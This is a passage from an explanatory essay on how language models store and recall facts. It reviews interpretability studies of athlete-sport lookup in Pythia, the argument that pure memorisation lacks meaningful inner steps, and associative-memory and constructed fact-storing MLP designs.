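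When a head attends to a single position, it multiplies the vector there by a fixed matrix. The team combined this matrix with the one that turns the model's final vector into word scores to get a probe for the three sports from the model's own weights. Unlike a trained probe, this one cannot memorise the athletes it is tested on. When the probe replaced everything from layer 16 onwards, it picked the right sport for 98 per cent of the athletes.

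Next, the team applied the probe to earlier layers and removed parts of the model, mostly by replacing their outputs with averages. Layer numbers start at 0.

| What remains of the model | Accuracy after layer 6 | Accuracy after layer 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything up to that layer | about 90% | 98% |
| The name alone, with no attention from layer 2 on | 85% | 94% |
| The same, without MLP layer 1 | 81% | 90% |

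Removing attention in layer 0 or layer 1 severely reduced accuracy, because those layers combine the parts of the name. Most of the lookup therefore seemed to happen in MLP layers 2 to 6, which have about 50,000 neurons. The team chose layer 6 as the endpoint partly for convenience. Accuracy rose gradually across layers, and they could have stopped almost anywhere between layers 4 and 15.

For names of two tokens, they could simplify the input as well:

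*x* = first(Michael) + last(Jordan)

Here "first" and "last" are tables with one vector for each token. The five MLP layers turn this sum into three scores, one per sport, and the highest score matched the correct sport 86 per cent of the time on a filtered set of names. This reduced the problem from explaining a whole language model to explaining a small network with a simple input and output.

### Joining the names in one step

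A neuron that reads this sum directly cannot respond to every basketball player and to nobody else. Before the activation function, its value *v* is a weighted sum plus a constant, so

*v*(Michael Jordan) + *v*(Tim Duncan) = *v*(Michael Duncan) + *v*(Tim Jordan)

because both sides contain the same four names. If the neuron is active only when *v* is positive, and it is active for both real players, then the left side is positive. At least one value on the right must be positive too, so the neuron also responds to Michael Duncan or Tim Jordan.

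One way around this is for neurons to detect particular names. Under the Google DeepMind team's first hypothesis, single-step detokenization, these neurons detect combinations like "Michael" with "Jordan" and immediately add every fact the model stores about that person. Beckmann's idealised neuron works like this. To allow for superposition, the team assumed that each neuron responds to many names and that each name activates its own set of neurons.

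If every neuron maps names directly to facts, the five MLP layers should not depend on one another. The researchers tested this by cutting the connections between pairs of layers, replacing what one layer passed to another with its average. Performance fell significantly, especially when they cut connections from layer 2. This evidence is weak on its own, because layer 2 might change all names in the same simple way, such as by doubling the surname's vector, and the later layers might just be adjusted to that change.

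The hypothesis also implies that the same neurons matter for every fact about a person. The team found nine facts about Jordan that the model could recall, including his sport, his team, his shirt number and his role in *Space Jam*. They replaced one neuron's activation at a time with its average and measured the effect on each answer. The effects on different facts were almost uncorrelated. Only the year he entered the NBA draft and the year he played at the Olympics showed a moderate correlation, perhaps because both answers are years. This test covered only one athlete, and other neurons may compensate when one is removed, but a mechanism that retrieves all of Jordan's facts together should have produced a clear correlation.

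Finally, the neurons that directly raise the score of a sport should be the ones that detect the combination of names. To measure this, the team used what they called the non-linear excess:

excess = *a*(Michael Jordan) − *a*(another Jordan) − *a*(another Michael) + *a*(neither name)

where *a* is a neuron's average activation for names of that kind. A neuron that simply adds up evidence from the two names has an excess of 0. One that has a value of 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for everyone else has an excess of 1. The researchers compared the total excess with the part that the neuron's own activation function contributed. The median share was about 23 per cent, so earlier layers had usually done most of the work of combining the names. They warn that this test involved many subjective choices, although the result held up when they varied them.

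The three tests make the strong version of the hypothesis very unlikely, so Pythia is very unlikely to have a neuron that retrieves everything about Jordan. Some neurons may still join names in one step as part of a longer process.

### Scrambling the names before looking them up

The second hypothesis is that the model scrambles names before looking them up. The first few MLP layers might act like a hash function, which turns each input into a random-looking output so that similar inputs no longer have similar outputs. "Michael Jordan" would then get a vector unrelated to the one for "Michael Smith". Because these vectors would no longer be sums of a first name and a surname, a single basketball neuron in a later layer could respond to Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan without responding to Michael Duncan.

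Pure hashing would treat familiar and unfamiliar names alike and carry no information about an athlete's sport. A probe should therefore do no better than chance until the lookup begins, then improve sharply. The team trained probes on 80 per cent of the athletes and tested them on the rest. Accuracy rose fairly smoothly from layer to layer, with a larger increase between layers 4 and 5. The researchers also recombined first names and surnames to make unfamiliar names, and the MLP outputs for these were smaller than for the real names, even in layer 1.

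Other evidence supports a weaker version of the hashing hypothesis. The outputs of most MLP layers were 60 to 70 per cent of the way to completely breaking the additive pattern in the equation for Jordan and Duncan. The residual stream, which also retains its earlier contents, went from about 30 per cent after layer 2 to 50 per cent after layer 6. Layers with random weights broke the pattern much less. Hashing would break the pattern this way, but the break could also be a side effect of some other computation. The team concluded that partial hashing might be part of the mechanism, and admitted that the idea had become extremely hard to falsify.

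One neuron, in layer 5, did have a recognisable role. Given a random baseball player and a random athlete from another sport, it was more active for the baseball player about 89 per cent of the time. Replacing its activation with the average raised the model's loss, a measure of prediction error, from 0.167 to 0.284 on baseball players. Part of its role was to amplify information about baseball already in the residual stream. On other text it also responded to cricket and to the "goal" in "goalkeeping", so "baseball neuron" is an accurate name only for its behaviour on athletes.

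This neuron is of limited help to someone who holds the reductive standard. Its value for Babe Ruth already predicts his sport fairly well, so an explanation that starts there assumes much of what it should explain. To test whether the neuron recognised individual players, the researchers removed from each athlete's vector everything that could be built from the other athletes' vectors. The neuron still did somewhat better than chance, at about 60 per cent on the same measure. They later realised that this result could be misleading, because the procedure may not remove all the information that baseball players share when the vectors are noisy. They published the experiment as a warning to others.

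### Adding up many weak guesses

A third possibility is that no single neuron is reliable but the sum of many is. Bagging, a machine-learning method, combines weak classifiers in a similar way. Suppose 101 neurons each choose between two sports, each is right 60 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. A majority vote would then be right about 98 per cent of the time. This kind of explanation would come closest to meeting the reductive standard, for the same reason as in the invented network where three neurons vote.

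The Google DeepMind team suggested this idea but did not test it. Its simplest form fits poorly with their other results, since independent classifiers would work in parallel, whereas the five layers depend on one another. In a more complex version, later neurons might refine the outputs of earlier ones. The researchers had no efficient way to search through such variants, because each hypothesis they rejected had many similar ones that were harder to test. They also doubted that confirming one would be much use if the intermediate steps still had no meaning.

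### Treating the lookup as a black box

After the equivalent of six or seven months of full-time work, Nanda and colleagues largely gave up on working out the mechanism. Their best guess is that the early layers produce a *multi-token embedding*. The early MLP layers seem to act as a lookup table for names and other multi-token phrases, similar to the table that gives each token its embedding, where nobody looks for intermediate steps. The resulting vector at "Jordan" has directions for his sport, his team and other attributes, which later layers can read.

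They recommend treating these layers as a black box and studying what the embedding represents and how later layers use it. They recommend this partly because a lookup of unrelated facts may have no meaningful inner steps, and partly because they expect most of the computation relevant to AI safety to happen in the middle and late layers. For facts of this kind, their advice amounts to adopting the representational standard.

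The comparison with an embedding table has limits. Researchers can list the table's roughly 50,000 entries, but there are far more possible phrases. Nanda and colleagues avoid this problem by considering only the names of known people and things. They concede that without understanding the lookup, it may be hard to check that one has found every fact it adds. Separately, they compared vectors computed from the full text with vectors computed from only the last few tokens. The two often differed slightly even at layer 0, so the early layers do more than look up phrases.

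Nanda and colleagues say they are nowhere near ruling out an interpretable mechanism, and they point out that 1,500 facts are few compared with the number of neurons involved. Their guess covers only simple recall about a named person or thing, and may not apply to questions that take several steps, such as naming the capital of the state containing Dallas. They still took their failure as evidence against the ambition of reverse-engineering an entire model.

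In a later comment for a review of posts from 2023, Nanda called the results "fairly negative" and said the project had taken much longer than it should have. Nanda still considered it one of the most trustworthy studies of factual recall, while admitting to bias, and thought that using probes to find where information first appears was widely useful. Nanda's main lesson was to try other approaches, such as transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate MLP layers using more readable features. Nanda had seen only a few scattered examples of work that built on the study.

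A reader, Roger Dearnaley, suggested retraining the five layers to give one athlete a different sport and then checking which weights had changed. Nanda replied that training might leave the old fact in place and add a stronger one, as editing with ROME seems to do.

### Follow-up work

Most later research that draws on the study concerns where the lookup happens. Beckmann and Queloz, for instance, cite it alongside Geva and colleagues as evidence that MLP layers are the main place where models add information about a subject.

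Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a preliminary follow-up on an 18-layer model. Using learned features, the researchers found a basketball feature at "Jordan" by layer 9. They also found a feature that responds to the ends of certain names, such as "Judas Priest", and suspected that it helps join first names to surnames. To test this, they replaced a handful of athletes' surnames with "Smith". The model still named the original sport for exactly those athletes whose answers had not depended much on this feature. For example, "Serena" may be enough to suggest tennis without being joined to a surname.

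Transcoders have made the parts of the lookup easier to read but have not shown how those parts work together. When Ameisen and colleagues traced the Jordan prompt for Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, they found a feature in layer 1 that already responded to "Michael Jordan". They also found features for "Michael", for other celebrities, and for Jordan together with unrelated concepts. They called this a complex set of mechanisms and put all these features in a single group in their diagram.

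Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) also used the athlete circuit as a test case for methods in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. They replaced everything outside the circuit and found that its accuracy depended heavily on the replacement. The circuit never gave the right answer with activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, but it did far better with average activations. Activations from the other prompt add evidence for the wrong sport, which evidently outweighed the circuit's own signal. They do not think this refutes the original study, which aimed to locate the lookup, not to find a complete circuit. But it does mean that the simplified model's accuracies depend on averaging out the rest of the network.

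Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) have since taken a different approach in *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, constructing MLPs that store chosen facts rather than searching for facts in trained ones.

A more recent result challenges the view that the lookup cannot be traced to particular neurons. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, searched for "entity cells", single MLP neurons that respond strongly and consistently to one person, place or thing. In Qwen2.5-7B, the best candidate was in layers 0 to 5 for 99 per cent of the 200 well-known entities they tested. Multiplying the activation of Barack Obama's neuron by −3 reduced the model's recall of facts about him from 1.0 to 0.12, on a scale based on the probability of the right answers, but hardly changed its recall of facts about Donald Trump. Of the 200 neurons, 131 had a comparably selective effect.

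Activating a neuron could also make the model recall facts. Yona and colleagues replaced the name in a question with "X", put an average entity vector at that position, and activated one entity's neuron. They tried this on 109 questions that the model could answer when the name was present. The right answer was among the model's top five predictions 63 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent when they activated another entity's neuron.

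These interventions were strong. Multiplying an activation by −3 reverses the neuron's normal output and triples its strength, which is a bigger change than switching the neuron off. For the activation test, the researchers used the strength that worked best for each entity. The effects were weaker in the other models they tested, which did not include Pythia. Some neurons were also linked to more than one entity. Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid shared a neuron, which may therefore respond to the word "Madrid".

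Even so, a neuron that affects many facts about Obama is hard to reconcile with the finding that different neurons matter for different facts about Jordan. The DeepMind team tested only layers 2 to 6, so they would have missed such a neuron for Jordan in layer 1. But removing MLP layer 1 lowered their simplified model's accuracy by only four percentage points, so Pythia is unlikely to rely on such a neuron for his sport. The two models may store facts differently.

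Yona and colleagues think an entity cell gives access to facts distributed over other parts of the network. If so, the Obama neuron identifies Obama without encoding whom he married, and an explanation could cite the neuron without breaking the reductive standard. The explanation would still have to show how the later layers get from Obama to "Michelle".

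## Whether a memorised lookup has any inner steps to explain

Yona and colleagues' Obama neuron does not explain how the later layers get from Obama to "Michelle". There may be no intermediate steps to find, only the memorised fact. After failing to find the steps from an athlete's name to a sport, researchers at Google DeepMind argued that a network that purely memorises has no meaningful inner steps. If they are right, nobody can meet the reductive standard for such facts, however good the tools become.

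### The argument from pure memorisation

The argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of feature. A *microfeature* picks out one example or a few closely related ones, such as "is Michael Jordan". A *macrofeature* applies to many examples, such as "first name is George", and is relevant if it helps to determine the answer. A first name hardly helps to determine which sport an athlete plays. The researchers compare this to describing a gas either by the position and velocity of every molecule or by its temperature and pressure. Most questions about gases can be answered from temperature and pressure alone, but a memorisation problem is like a question that can be answered only from the full list of molecules.

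The argument has five steps:

1. In a pure memorisation task, known examples are no help with new ones, except by showing how common each answer is. Knowing that LeBron James plays for the Lakers doesn't tell anyone which team Donovan Mitchell plays for.
2. Such a task therefore has no relevant macrofeature. If it had one, people could use it to make better guesses about new examples.
3. Over a fixed set of inputs, every neuron is exactly a weighted sum of microfeatures. A neuron with the value 3 for LeBron James and 1 for the baseball player Aaron Judge is "3 × is LeBron James + 1 × is Aaron Judge", and so on down the list. Each neuron is thus a lookup table, and the network's output is a sum of such tables.
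4. None of these sums has a better description as a macrofeature, because relevant macrofeatures don't exist and the network has no need for irrelevant ones.
5. A circuit explanation needs intermediate states that mean something. The only interpretation left is the table itself, entry by entry.

Step 3 holds for any network, including one that generalises. For example, one could describe a handwritten-digit classifier as a table of its outputs for the 70,000 images in a standard collection. That would be a poor explanation because a better one exists, for instance that a certain neuron responds to vertical edges on the left of the image.

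The argument therefore rests mainly on step 4. The researchers illustrate it with coloured points on a plane. If the colours form a checkerboard of nine clusters, "is in cluster 5" is a relevant macrofeature. If the colours are random, the blue points have nothing in common except being blue. They also trained small networks to map pairs of integers to random labels, and found no meaningful intermediate states in those either.

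### Four athletes and two neurons

In an invented example of such a network, two neurons each add a number to a score, and the network answers "basketball" if the total is positive and "baseball" if it is negative.

| Athlete | Sport | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | basketball | 6 | −5 | 1 |
| B | baseball | 2 | −4 | −2 |
| C | basketball | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| D | baseball | 4 | −6 | −2 |

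The totals give the right sport for all four athletes, but the best single threshold on either neuron gets only three right. Neuron 1 has both its highest and its lowest value for basketball players. If we rank the athletes by neuron 2, the sports alternate.

Whether neuron 1 encodes A's sport depends on the sense of "encode". Its four values all differ, so anyone with the table can work out the athlete from the value, and then the sport. In the weakest sense, each neuron encodes the sport completely, but it also encodes whether the athlete was born on an odd-numbered day just as completely. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (Becker, Konrad and colleagues, 2026) makes use of this by assigning random labels to training examples and training extra output layers to predict those labels from a network's intermediate states. Because the labels are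 arbitrary, success shows that the states distinguish the examples, but does not show what the examples have in common.

A linear probe on a single neuron applies only one threshold, so neither neuron encodes the sport in the second sense. A slightly more complex probe, with two thresholds, can read the sport from neuron 1 by answering "baseball" for values between 1 and 5. Reading the sport from neuron 2 takes three thresholds.

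To test for the strongest sense, we can patch C's value for neuron 1 into the network while it processes A. The total becomes 0 − 5 = −5, and the answer changes to "baseball", although A and C both play basketball. Neuron 1 is necessary for the network to get A right, but the network doesn't use the neuron's value as information about the sport.

In this sense, "6 − 5 is positive, so the answer is basketball" derives the fact from parts that do not encode it. The explanation still fails the reductive standard, which also requires each part to have a describable role. The only description of neuron 1 is a list of its values, "6 for A, 2 for B, 0 for C and 4 for D". Training only had to find numbers whose totals have the right signs, and countless others would have worked. For example, neuron 1 could have had the values 1, −1, 1 and −1, with neuron 2 at zero throughout, and neuron 1 would then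 have encoded basketball directly. The same table of facts can therefore produce parts that encode the sport or parts that don't.

### "Plays basketball" as a macrofeature

The feature "plays basketball" is an obvious counterexample to step 2, because it applies to many athletes and determines the answer perfectly. The Google DeepMind team acknowledge this in a footnote, but exclude the feature because the network has it only after looking up the answer. They exclude "plays basketball and is taller than 6 feet 8 inches" for the same reason.

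The reductive standard can fairly exclude a part that means "plays basketball", because that part encodes the fact. The representational standard allows an explanation to cite such a part, so the argument from memorisation doesn't count against that standard.

The exclusion assumes that the lookup happens at a definite point. In Pythia, probes read the sport increasingly accurately across layers, and the baseball neuron in layer 5 partly amplified information already there. A state in layer 4 might mean "probably plays baseball", and layer 5 could use it. If every state that carries some information about the sport counts as downstream, the lookup has no meaningful inner states by definition, so no experiment could show otherwise.

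A model could also store one fact by way of another. For example, it might retrieve that Jordan played for the Chicago Bulls and infer from this that he played basketball. "Played for the Bulls" applies to many people, helps determine the sport, and differs from the fact we want to explain. The researchers describe a similar case, in which every point has a colour and a shape. Neither follows from the point's position, but blue points are nearly always circles and red points nearly always crosses. A network could save space by memorising the colours, deriving the shapes from them, and separately storing only the shapes that don't fit the pattern.

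Such an explanation would resemble the route from Dallas to Austin through Texas. It would meet the reductive standard for Jordan's sport, but the step from Jordan to the Bulls would still be a lookup. It is uncertain whether models store sports this way. In Pythia, the neurons that mattered for one fact about Jordan mostly differed from those that mattered for his other facts, which counts against a shared route in his case.

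### Rules of thumb and their exceptions

The researchers call such cases "memorisation with rules of thumb". In English plurals, for example, adding "s" is right for most nouns, but a learner has to memorise "children" separately. An explanation can cite the macrofeatures behind the rule, and only the exceptions require a pure lookup.

Many real facts probably belong in this category. Even for athletes, a probe can predict the sport better than chance from the last token of the name alone, and the name's cultural origin may be another clue. The team ignored these clues in their argument because they thought Pythia was much more accurate than such clues could explain.

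Experiments can help separate the two parts of such a task. When Saynova and colleagues blocked attention from the last position to the subject in GPT-2, the probability of the answer fell by up to 80 per cent for real recall and 40 per cent for guesses, but hardly fell for answers based on cues. They also trained a small classifier to tell real recall, cue-based answers, guesses and ordinary text apart using only the results of causal tracing. It was right 72 to 78 per cent of the time in three models, against 25 per cent by chance. Researchers could therefore check roughly which kind of answer they have before deciding what kind of explanation to look for.

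Exceptions can also have inner steps. *Reason to Rote* (2025) examined models that had memorised wrong answers to problems such as additions, alongside many right ones. Probes found the correct sums inside the models even as they produced wrong answers, which would not be expected if a separate mechanism handled those answers. The models apparently computed intermediate results as usual, then reused them in later layers to produce the memorised error. When memorisation failed, they gave the correct answer. A language model might similarly reach "children" by overriding "childs". This finding helps explain exceptions to a rule, but not facts that have no rule behind them, such as which sport a named person plays.

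### Structure in memorised facts

Step 4 also assumes that a network won't represent what its task does not require. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, found that networks often do. They trained transformers to memorise which points are neighbours in a large graph, made up of paths that leave one central point and never meet again. Each training example linked one point to the next on a path.

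A network could store these links in two ways. Let *e*(*u*) be the vector for station *u*, and let the score measure how strongly the network predicts *v* after *u*:

lookup: score(*u*, *v*) = *e*(*u*)ᵀ *W* *e*(*v*)

geometry: score(*u*, *v*) = *e*(*u*) · *e*(*v*)

In a lookup, the vectors are arbitrary labels and the matrix *W* contains the table. In the geometric version, the vectors are arranged so that neighbours score highly without a separate table, and stations on the same line end up close together even if they never appeared in the same example.

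The transformers used geometry, in that the vector for the last station on a line was more similar to the vector for that line's first stop than to the vectors for other first stops, even when the training data consisted only of neighbouring pairs. In another experiment, Noroozizadeh and colleagues also taught the models the first stop on the way to 75 per cent of the final stations. The models then named the first stop for the rest with up to 100 per cent accuracy, in graphs of up to 50,000 stations. With a plain lookup, they would have had to work backwards through as many as ten stations without having practised the intermediate steps.

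A lookup would have been easier to learn. When the researchers froze the vectors in small networks, the same networks stored the links as a plain table. In wide networks, a table formed in two training steps, while the geometry took about a hundred. The geometry also appeared without weight decay or dropout, two standard techniques that discourage networks from memorising their data. Noroozizadeh and colleagues trace the geometry to a mathematical bias in how a much simpler model learns, but leave open what causes it in transformers.

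"Is on line 7" is a macrofeature that no training example mentioned, and it contributes to recall because closeness determines the score. We could therefore explain the network's prediction of a station partly by the station being on the right line. Explaining why the network picks the next station on that line would still require the exact positions of individual vectors, so some of the explanation would remain a list.

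Whether this applies to athletes depends on how the facts are connected. A list that pairs each name with a random sport contains no chains for a network to learn. In ordinary text, however, Jordan is linked to the Bulls, and the Bulls to Chicago and to other players. Pure memorisation may therefore describe an isolated column of facts better than it describes everything a language model knows. Noroozizadeh and colleagues note that the evidence for this kind of reasoning is so far limited to symbolic tasks like theirs.

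Results from networks trained on random labels are mixed. According to *Memorization in image classification* (2026), networks that perfectly memorised the same random labels gave substantially different answers on new images, as one would expect if the task contained no structure for all of them to find. But memorising some examples helped with others, even when the images were random pixels, so the memorised entries were not independent.

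### Explaining how a table is organised

People might be able to explain how a lookup is organised even if its states have no meaning. In the example with four athletes, the two neurons mostly cancel each other out and the remainder gives the sport, except for athlete C, for whom neuron 1 contributes nothing. Similarly, alphabetical order explains how people find a number in a phone book, but not why a particular person has that number.

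The Google DeepMind team accept that such explanations are possible, and give the sum of many weak guesses as an example. They also suggest using influence functions to ask why a network gives an answer instead of how. These functions estimate how much each training example contributed to the answer. For a network trained only on a list of facts, this would merely return the list. It could be more informative for a language model, which memorises facts as a by-product of predicting text.

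Another approach is to build a lookup whose organisation is known from the start. Hazy Research's *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (2026) gives a formula for the weights of an MLP that stores chosen facts, and describes this as "constructive, rather than mechanistic" interpretability. The formula completely explains the constructed network, but a trained network may store the same facts differently.

### Canary strings

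Canary strings are perhaps the purest example of memorisation in real language models. Researchers add these unique sequences of characters to documents containing test questions, so that developers can recognise the documents and remove them from training data. The best-known is a string of hexadecimal digits from BIG-bench, a collection of tests published in 2022. According to the LessWrong post *reasons to care about canary strings*, GPT-4, Gemini 3 Pro and several Claude models, including Opus 4.5, have reproduced it.

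A hexadecimal digit has 16 possible values. If the string is random, the earlier digits don't help predict the next one, so a model that has never seen the string has a one in 16 chance of guessing each digit. The string contains no clue comparable to a name's origin or an athlete's team.

Reciting a memorised string of digits could involve more than one step. Attention heads might collect the last few digits, which identify the current place in the string, and an MLP layer might then supply the next digit. The first step would work the same way for any string, and only the second would need a lookup table.

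Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) found in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* that models rely partly on general abilities to recite text. They continued training Pythia models on the models' usual data with a few new passages inserted, and trained control models without the passages. The controls correctly predicted about a quarter of the tokens that the other models had memorised, so part of what looked like memorisation was ordinary prediction.

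For the remaining tokens, Huang and colleagues copied activations from a model that had memorised a passage into its control, which had been trained without the passage. The control could then produce the next one or two memorised tokens, but almost never four in a row. For most layers, more than half of the successful cases still worked when the control used its own weights for that layer. For a few layers, only about 30 per cent did, and those layers probably store much of what is specific to the passage.

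Knowledge of language doesn't help a model memorise random digits. The study's closest equivalent to random digits is passages with shuffled tokens. Models memorised these less well than the originals in all but one comparison, but still memorised some. Huang and colleagues suggest that models may learn a general way to store random text by training on web addresses, identification codes and the digits of π. If so, researchers could explain how models store canary strings in general, but would still have to refer to a lookup table to explain any particular digit.

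Finding the parts of a model that reproduce memorised text doesn't show whether those parts carry out meaningful steps. *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (2025) found a circuit of 141 connections, 0.43 per cent of the model, that determines whether the model reproduces memorised text. A second circuit, of 14 connections, was mainly responsible for continuing the text. It did poorly on the first task and, according to the paper, may be incomplete. Even a full list of its connections wouldn't show what the parts represent.

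### Scrambled names

Hashing, which the team tested in Pythia, is the limiting case for names. Suppose the scrambling gave every name a vector *h* of length 1, at right angles to the vector for every other name. (Real networks have too few dimensions for this, so the angles could only be approximately right.) The incoming weights of a basketball neuron in a later layer could then be the sum of the vectors for all basketball players:

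*w* = *h*(Michael Jordan) + *h*(Tim Duncan) + *h*(Scottie Pippen) + …

For Michael Jordan, the neuron's value is *w* · *h*(Michael Jordan) = 1 + 0 + 0 + … = 1. For Babe Ruth, every term is zero.

As the argument from memorisation predicts, a scrambled vector means only "this is Michael Jordan". But the scrambling has a clear role, which is to make the vectors for different names unrelated. This requires no knowledge of sports, and Google DeepMind's researchers expect that even a layer with random weights would do it reasonably well. Step 5 of their argument leaves out explanations like this one, which describes what an operation does to the whole set of names without giving the individual states any further meaning.

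The basketball neuron is different, because its weights contain a separate term for each player. If we subtract *h*(Michael Jordan) from *w*, the neuron stops responding to Jordan but responds to everyone else as before. That term encodes the fact that Jordan plays basketball, just as the outgoing weight of Beckmann's idealised neuron does. We could divide the term into individual numbers, but none of them would have a role of its own. No explanation of such a network could meet the reductive standard, and a complete explanation would have to end with the term for Jordan. The evidence from Pythia supports only a partial form of hashing, so a real lookup may have more structure than this.

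## Small networks whose storage of facts can be derived mathematically

The basketball neuron that reads scrambled names works only if the names' vectors are at right angles, and a space of *d* dimensions can contain only *d* such vectors. In a network that stores more than *d* names, some of the vectors must overlap. Researchers have built small networks that store facts this way and have proved how many facts each design can hold. In some of these networks, one can derive a fact from parts that do not encode it.

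### Overlapping keys

An *associative memory* is a matrix that stores pairs. Each pair has a key *k*, such as the vector for a name, and an output *v*, such as the vector for a sport. The matrix is a sum of outer products:

*W* = *v*₁*k*₁ᵀ + *v*₂*k*₂ᵀ + … + *v*ₙ*k*ₙᵀ

The outer product *vk*ᵀ is the grid of numbers we get by multiplying every entry of *v* by every entry of *k*. To look up a key, the network multiplies *W* by it. If all keys have length 1, the result is

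*Wk*ⱼ = *v*ⱼ + Σ *v*ᵢ(*k*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ), summed over every other pair *i*

The network returns the stored output *v*ⱼ plus *interference* from every other stored output, in proportion to how much that output's key overlaps with the key being looked up.

In the simplest case, the output is a single number, say +1 for basketball and −1 for baseball, and *W* is a single list of weights. If Michael Jordan's key is (1, 0) and Babe Ruth's is (0.6, 0.8), the weights are (1, 0) − (0.6, 0.8) = (0.4, −0.8). Jordan's reading is 0.4 and Ruth's is 0.24 − 0.64 = −0.4. Both have the right sign, but interference has reduced their magnitude from 1 to 0.4.

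If we now add Scottie Pippen, who also played basketball, with the key (0, 1), the weights become (0.4, 0.2). Ruth's reading becomes 0.24 + 0.16 = 0.4, so the memory now gives Ruth's sport as basketball.

| Athlete | Key | Right sign | Two athletes stored | Three stored | Three stored, overlaps cubed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | (1, 0) | + | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.784 |
| Ruth | (0.6, 0.8) | − | −0.4 | 0.4 | −0.272 |
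| Pippen | (0, 1) | + | | 0.2 | 0.488 |

No other choice of weights would have helped. Ruth's key is 0.6 times Jordan's plus 0.8 times Pippen's, so his reading is always the same weighted sum of theirs and must be positive if both of theirs are. A similar constraint applies to neurons whose input is the sum of a first name and a surname.

The network can avoid this error by responding to the cube of each overlap, as the last column shows. Cubing shrinks 0.6 to 0.216 and 0.8 to 0.512, but leaves a key's overlap with itself at 1. Ruth's reading is then −1 + 0.216 + 0.512 = −0.272, which is right. Cubing requires a non-linear step, such as the one in an MLP layer.

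Whether an explanation of this memory meets the reductive standard depends on how we divide the memory into parts. If the parts are the stored pairs, the explanation fails because each part is itself a fact. But the finished memory for three athletes contains only two weights, 0.4 and 0.2, and many other sets of pairs would have produced the same weights. If the parts are the weights, neither corresponds to a particular athlete. Each weight specifies how much one coordinate counts towards basketball, which is informative only if the coordinates mean something.

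### How many facts fit

Interference limits how many facts a memory can hold. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) derives these limits for random keys and outputs. A rough version of the calculation is short when the only outputs are +1 and −1. Two random vectors of length 1 typically overlap by about 1/√*d*, with either sign, so *N* such overlaps add up to interference of about √(*N*/*d*). This stays below the signal of 1 only while *N* is less than *d*.

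If every key has its own output vector, the outputs hardly overlap either. Each leak shrinks to about 1/*d*, the total leak is about √*N*/*d*, and the memory can hold up to about *d*² pairs. With 100 dimensions, that is 10,000 pairs rather than 100, ignoring logarithmic factors that reduce both figures. Nichani and colleagues prove the *d*² result and note that capacity may fall to about *d* when keys share outputs. Facts about which sport an athlete plays are an example of this less favourable case, because hundreds of players share each answer.

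An MLP layer can store more facts by raising overlaps to a power, as in the cubed example. With *m* neurons, Nichani and colleagues' design stores about *m* × *d* facts, again up to logarithmic factors. They also trained one-layer transformers on random facts and found that the number of facts a model could learn grew in proportion to its total number of weights. On one set of about a thousand facts, they could replace MLP weights with attention weights, within limits, and keep accuracy close to perfect, so we can't tell from a network's capacity which of its parts hold the facts.

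The same mathematics can describe training. For a simplified model with many more subjects than relations, Nichani and colleagues proved that the model goes through a stage where it has learned which answers fit a relation but ignores the subject. Asked for the capital of France at that stage, it would name the capital of a random country. The proof derives the order of events from the training rule, which explains how facts enter the weights, at least in the simplified model.

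Counting bits gives the minimum number of weights that any network needs to store a set of facts. If each of *F* facts can have any of *F* answers, storing them takes *F* log₂ *F* bits, and so a number of weights at least proportional to *F* log *F*. Facts with fewer possible answers need less. The Google DeepMind study used 1,500 athletes, each matched to one of three sports, which takes only 1,500 × log₂ 3, or about 2,400 bits. Earlier studies had estimated that trained transformers store about 2 to 3.6 bits per weight. Even at the lower rate, about 1,200 weights would be enough, a tiny fraction of those in the five layers that the team examined. The amount of information in the facts therefore does little to constrain how those layers store them.

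### Networks built to store facts

Nichani and colleagues' guarantee for MLPs requires about (log *F*)¹¹ times the minimum number of parameters. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) removes this excess for well-separated answers by giving each answer a short code. An encoder turns the name into the answer's code, and a linear decoder turns the code into a vector that scores highest on the right answer.

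For example, four sports could have two-digit codes: basketball (+1, +1), baseball (+1, −1), football (−1, +1) and tennis (−1, −1). (The real codes are longer lists of arbitrary numbers.) A separate group of neurons computes each digit. For Jordan, both groups output +1. The decoder multiplies each output by the matching digit in a sport's code and adds the products. Basketball scores 2, baseball and football score 0, and tennis scores −2.

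The first group narrows Jordan's sport to basketball or baseball, and the second narrows it to basketball or football. Neither group alone encodes his sport, but each has a describable role, and together they determine the answer. The explanation therefore meets the reductive standard, but partly because it splits the fact into two parts. In the simplest version of the encoder, each key has a 1 in one position and a −1 in another. We can think of the position of the 1 as a first name and the position of the −1 as a surname. Within each group, the first name activates a single neuron, and the surname selects the weight of that neuron that holds the digit. This is a lookup table with one weight for each digit of each fact.

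For more general keys, Dugan and colleagues choose some of the encoder's weights at random and find the rest by solving a system with one equation per fact. Each solved weight therefore depends on many facts. A group of neurons still has a clear role, computing one digit, but a single neuron within it doesn't.

*MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which single neurons do have a role. The design resembles the sum of many weak guesses that the Google DeepMind team suggested but did not test. Each neuron has random incoming weights, so every name activates it to some arbitrary degree. Its outgoing vector is the sum of all the answers, each multiplied by how strongly the corresponding name activates the neuron.

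Suppose neuron 1 has an activation of 2 for Jordan and 1 for Ruth, and neuron 2 has an activation of 1 for Jordan and 2 for Ruth. The outgoing vector of neuron 1 is then 2 × basketball + 1 × baseball, and that of neuron 2 is 1 × basketball + 2 × baseball. When the network looks up a name, it multiplies each outgoing vector by the neuron's activation for that name:

| Name | Answer | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Total |
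|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | basketball | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Jordan | baseball | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Ruth | basketball | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Ruth | baseball | 1 | 4 | 5 |

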